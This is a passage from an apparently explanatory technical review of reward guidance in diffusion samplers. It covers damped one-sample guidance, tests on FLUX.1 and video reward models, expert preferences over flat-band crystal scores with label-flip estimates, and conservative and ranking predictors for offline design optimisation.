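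The average in the formula for unfinished samples is usually impossible to compute exactly, so practical methods estimate it by drawing k possible finished samples from the current z and averaging exp(λ · r) over them. Each draw takes a lot of computation, so k is often small.

With k = 1, the logarithm and the exponential cancel. Over many small steps, the randomness of the draws averages out, and the sampler increases the average final reward instead of the correct value. In the example with two blurry images, it would steer toward the second.

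Dandapanthula and Boffi calculate the damage when the model's distribution is Gaussian and the reward is minus the squared distance from a chosen point. In one of their tests, the distribution has two dimensions, is centred at 0 and has a variance of 0.5 in each direction. The best point is 2.5 away, and λ = 3. Their formulas give these results:

| Method | Distance moved towards the best point | Variance in each direction | Average reward | Divergence from the model (nats) |
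|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0 | 0.5 | −7.25 | 0 |
| Exact guidance | 1.88 | 0.125 | −0.64 | 4.2 |
| Guidance with k = 1 | 3.07 | 0.025 | −0.38 | 11.5 |

One-sample guidance pushes samples past even the point with the highest reward, and the samples are nearly identical. Their reward is slightly higher than under exact guidance, but their divergence is almost three times as large. The reward in this example contains no error, so better labels would not help, although the result looks like the overoptimisation that reward models cause.

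The benefit of more draws grows very slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that using k draws instead of one moves the finished samples by at most a constant times the square root of log k, so going from 8 draws to 1,000 raises that limit by only about 80%.

Practical samplers often also have an error in the opposite direction. The exact method requires enough fresh noise during sampling to make the finished sample independent of the starting noise. Samplers that add less noise move too little towards high rewards and keep too much variety. This partly offsets the overshoot but does not restore the target.

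### Damping the reward in the early steps

In the Gaussian case, one-sample guidance points in the right direction at every step but pushes too hard. Dandapanthula and Boffi therefore replace λ with

λ / (1 + 2λs²)

where s² is the variance of the finished sample given the current one. This variance is large at the start and falls to zero at the end. In the example above, the strength would start at 0.75, reach 1.0 halfway through and return to 3 at the final step. The correction is exact when the distribution is Gaussian with equal variance in every direction and the reward is quadratic. In other cases, the developer has to treat the assumed variance of the finished samples as a setting to tune.

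Lowering λ by a constant factor does not work as well. In the same example, λ = 1.39 would give the right variance but move the samples by 2.23 instead of 1.88. The best adjustment to the reward's scale depends on how much noise is left in the sample.

Damping cannot fix the failure of gradient guidance to favor the better of two separate clusters. Suppose half of a model's samples fall in one cluster and half in another, and the reward is 0 throughout the first and −R throughout the second. The reward's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient guidance leaves the split at 50–50 for any finite k. Exact guidance would place a sample in the better cluster with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λR)).

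Running the sampler n times and keeping the best result raises the probability of picking the higher-scoring cluster to 1 − 2^(−n). This probability doesn't depend on λ or R, so it can also overshoot the one exact guidance gives. If λR = 1, exact guidance picks the higher-scoring cluster 73% of the time, while best-of-4 picks it 94% of the time. Best-of-n favours that cluster just as strongly when it scores higher only because of label noise.

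### Tests on an image generator

Dandapanthula and Boffi also tested damping on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. When the reward measured how blue an image was, ordinary guidance made a picture of a fox so blue that the fur was no longer orange. Damped guidance kept the fur orange and made the fox's sweater and the background blue. When the reward measured the brightness of one corner, ordinary guidance removed a welder from the scene to raise it. With ImageReward, which predicts human preferences, ordinary guidance left out the brush an archaeologist was supposed to hold. Damped guidance kept both the welder and the brush.

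These are illustrations, with four images for each method and settings chosen separately for each prompt. The experimenters also scaled every guidance gradient to the same length, a common technique for numerical stability. With k = 1, multiplying the reward by a constant would have changed nothing, so the tests provide little evidence about rewards that noisy labels have compressed.

In one test, each method generated 20 images from a prompt for a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER". The reward came from a vision-language model's answer to whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly readable. The table shows the average probability that the vision-language model gave to "yes".

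| Method | Single image | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Guidance with k = 1 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Guidance with k = 8 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Damped guidance with k = 1 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Ordinary guidance lowered the score it was supposed to raise, so it failed to optimise the reward rather than overoptimising it. Damping fixed this, but its advantage over no guidance is within the margin of error. Choosing the best of 16 images helped more than any form of guidance and made the four methods almost equal.

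### Training a reward on noisy videos

Another approach is to train a reward model on unfinished samples, so that the sampler does not have to predict the finished ones. Liu and colleagues collected about 182,000 comparisons of videos from 12 generators, in which professional annotators judged visual quality, motion quality and how well each video matched its prompt. To train the reward model for guidance, they added the same noise to both videos in each pair, in the generator's compressed internal format, and kept the original label. They varied the noise level across training and used the Bradley-Terry loss.

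With a reward for motion quality alone, guidance beat the unguided model in 74.6% of comparisons when the reward model had trained on noisy videos. When it had trained only on clean ones, guidance won 38.6%, which is worse than no guidance. Another method, which predicted the finished video from the noisy one and scored the prediction, produced unusable videos. The team judged these comparisons with its own reward model for finished videos, so the figures measure the learned score rather than human preference.

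Keeping the original label assumes that noise doesn't change which video is better. This is reasonable for mild noise, but in general the method doesn't learn the correct intermediate reward. In the example with two blurry images, the first would win 45% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. A reward fitted to those comparisons would score the first image 0.2 below the second, when it should be 0.8 above. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation depends on an assumption about the distributions at intermediate steps, and that they don't know how well this assumption holds in practice.

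In the same experiments, the generator did poorly on a quality that the reward left out. When guidance weighted visual and motion quality equally and gave no weight to matching the prompt, it won 86% and 93% of comparisons on the first two qualities but only 27% on the third. The developer could correct this by changing the weights, because the annotators had judged all three qualities. More labels on the two rewarded qualities would not have revealed the problem.

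### When experts disagree with a written score

The crystal study *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* examines whether a score that researchers specified is the right reward, using materials with flat bands. A band describes how an electron's energy changes with its momentum in a crystal. When a band is almost flat near the Fermi level (the energy up to which electrons fill the available states), interactions between electrons matter more. Such materials are candidates for unusual superconductivity and magnetism.

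The written score is based only on bands that stay within 0.2 electronvolts of the Fermi level for at least half of a standard path through the crystal's possible momenta. The score is the smallest amount by which any of those bands varies in energy. A crystal with no such band ranks last.

Ten experts compared the same 200 pairs of crystals. Where both the majority and the score had a preference, they agreed 83% of the time. To find out whether the remaining disagreement was random, the researchers checked how often the experts disagreed with one another. If two experts each departed from the score independently on 20% of the crystal pairs, they would disagree with each other on 32%. For 44 of the 45 pairs of experts, the two disagreed less often than independence would predict.

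Hard comparisons could produce the same pattern, because everyone tends to err on them. To test this, the researchers simulated experts who found some comparisons difficult but shared no criterion of their own. The simulations reached 44 of 45 in 4% to 9% of cases, so that count is weak evidence by itself. But the average gap between predicted and actual disagreement was 7.5 percentage points in the real data and 3.6 in the simulations, and none of the 400 simulations matched the real gap.

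This is good evidence that the experts shared something the score lacks, but it can't show whether that was a better criterion or a misreading of the diagrams. Part of the difference may also come from the instructions. For the votes used in training, the experts were told to look for a wide flat region, "ideally isolated from other bands", and the written score doesn't measure isolation.

### How many of the votes were mistakes

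The researchers collected 3,504 more votes to train a reward, and 21% of these disagreed with the written score. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model that accounts for flipped labels with the earlier formula, and estimated a flip rate of 5.0% (95% interval: 0.8% to 9.2%).

The study concludes that mistakes are too rare to explain the disagreement. Comparing 21% with 5% overstates the case, however. In a Bradley-Terry model, an annotator who chooses the worse of two similar crystals has made an ordinary error, not a flip, and such errors raise the 21% but not the 5%. The simulations are stronger evidence because they allow for difficult pairs.

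The estimated flip rate also depends on the method. The researchers tested theirs by labelling pairs with the written score and flipping a known share of the labels. For true rates of 0%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the estimates were 1.6%, 3.5%, 9.5% and 27.8%. A common approximation for diffusion models gave an estimate of 21.1% when no labels were flipped, and would have put the experts' flip rate at 20%.

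The loss function also protects against wrong labels. Under the usual logarithmic loss, the penalty for a label grows without limit as the model's probability for it approaches zero, so a few labels that contradict the model's confident predictions can dominate training. The study instead uses a Hölder loss, which caps the penalty for one label at about 4.3 under the study's setting.

### Guiding the crystal generator

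The fitted reward then guided a diffusion model that generates crystals. At each step the model proposed 32 continuations, and the sampler chose among them using a network's estimate of their final reward. This sampler can work with a reward that is flat in places because it doesn't need a gradient. However, it doesn't sample exactly from the target distribution, since the network learns the average final reward rather than the log of the expected exponential of that reward.

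A rater compared guided and unguided crystals generated from the same noise, without knowing which was which. The rater preferred the guided crystal in 65% of comparisons, excluding ties, or 60.5% if each tie counts as half a win. On the written score, the guided crystal did better in 57% of pairs.

The 65% comes from one rater, an author of the study, and from a reward fitted to only 1,172 votes that passed a quality check. With all 3,504 votes, the figure was 55%, and its 95% interval included 50%. Evidently the flip model and the robust loss did not make the larger, less carefully checked set as useful as the smaller one. The comparisons varied the labels and the training method but not the correction for flips, so they don't show how much the correction contributed.

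Of 7,958 guided crystals, 77 were in the top 5% on both the learned reward and the written score, compared with about 20 expected by chance. But 221 of the 796 crystals in the learned reward's top 10% had no band that qualified for the written score. The learned reward also gave high ranks to two known compounds that the written score would discard. KCo₂As₂ has a band that is flat along part of the path, and researchers have used this band to explain the compound's magnetic behaviour. CoGa has a dip in its available electron states just below the Fermi level, with a partly flat band at the dip's upper edge. The study also proposes new candidates, but nobody has yet made them in a laboratory.

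These results show that a written score can be the wrong target, but not that the best learned reward differs from the true one. If the true reward, r*, is what the experts prefer, then the study replaced a poor proxy with a function meant to recover r*, and corrected for label noise to bring that function closer to r*. That supports the view that the learned reward should match the true one.

The study's second use of guidance comes closer to a direct test because the true reward is known. The goal was to generate crystals whose acoustic vibrations have a higher maximum frequency, which can be computed and is related to how well the material conducts heat. The researchers turned computed frequencies into comparisons, fitted a reward to them and rescaled it to a fixed spread before using it for guidance. The guided crystal had the higher frequency in 83% of pairs where both crystals were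 valid, and in 75% when invalid crystals counted as losses. The study compares this generator only with the unguided one. Guiding a third generator with the frequency itself, at the same divergence, would show whether learning the reward from comparisons helped or hurt.

### Choosing designs from a fixed dataset

Materials and protein researchers also use learned rewards without a generator. In offline design optimisation, a developer starts with measured scores for a fixed set of designs and must propose a new one without further measurements. The usual method is to fit a predictor to the scores, then search for the design with the highest predicted score. The search tends to end at untested designs whose predicted scores are too high.

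Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, make the predictor pessimistic during training. They minimise

(squared prediction error) + α · (average prediction for designs found by search − average prediction for measured designs)

The second term lowers the predictions that a search would exploit, much like the pessimistic fine-tuning by Xu and colleagues. The resulting predictor fits the data less closely than ordinary regression, but it led to better designs than several earlier methods on tasks including protein sequences, robot bodies and superconducting materials.

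Tan, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank*, train the predictor to rank designs instead of predicting their scores. They found that squared error was only weakly related to the quality of the final design, while a measure of correct ordering predicted it much better. Their ranking models did better than twenty existing methods. Ranking suits the task because a search for the highest prediction, like best-of-n, depends only on the order of the predictions.

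Both methods depart from the best-fitting predictor, not from the true objective, which would still identify the best design if the developer could evaluate it. Ranking is also sensitive to noise. If each measurement has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the measurements will put two designs whose true scores differ by 0.1 in the wrong order 44% of the time. A ranking loss that weights all pairs equally counts this unreliable ordering as much as the ordering of two designs whose scores differ by 5.
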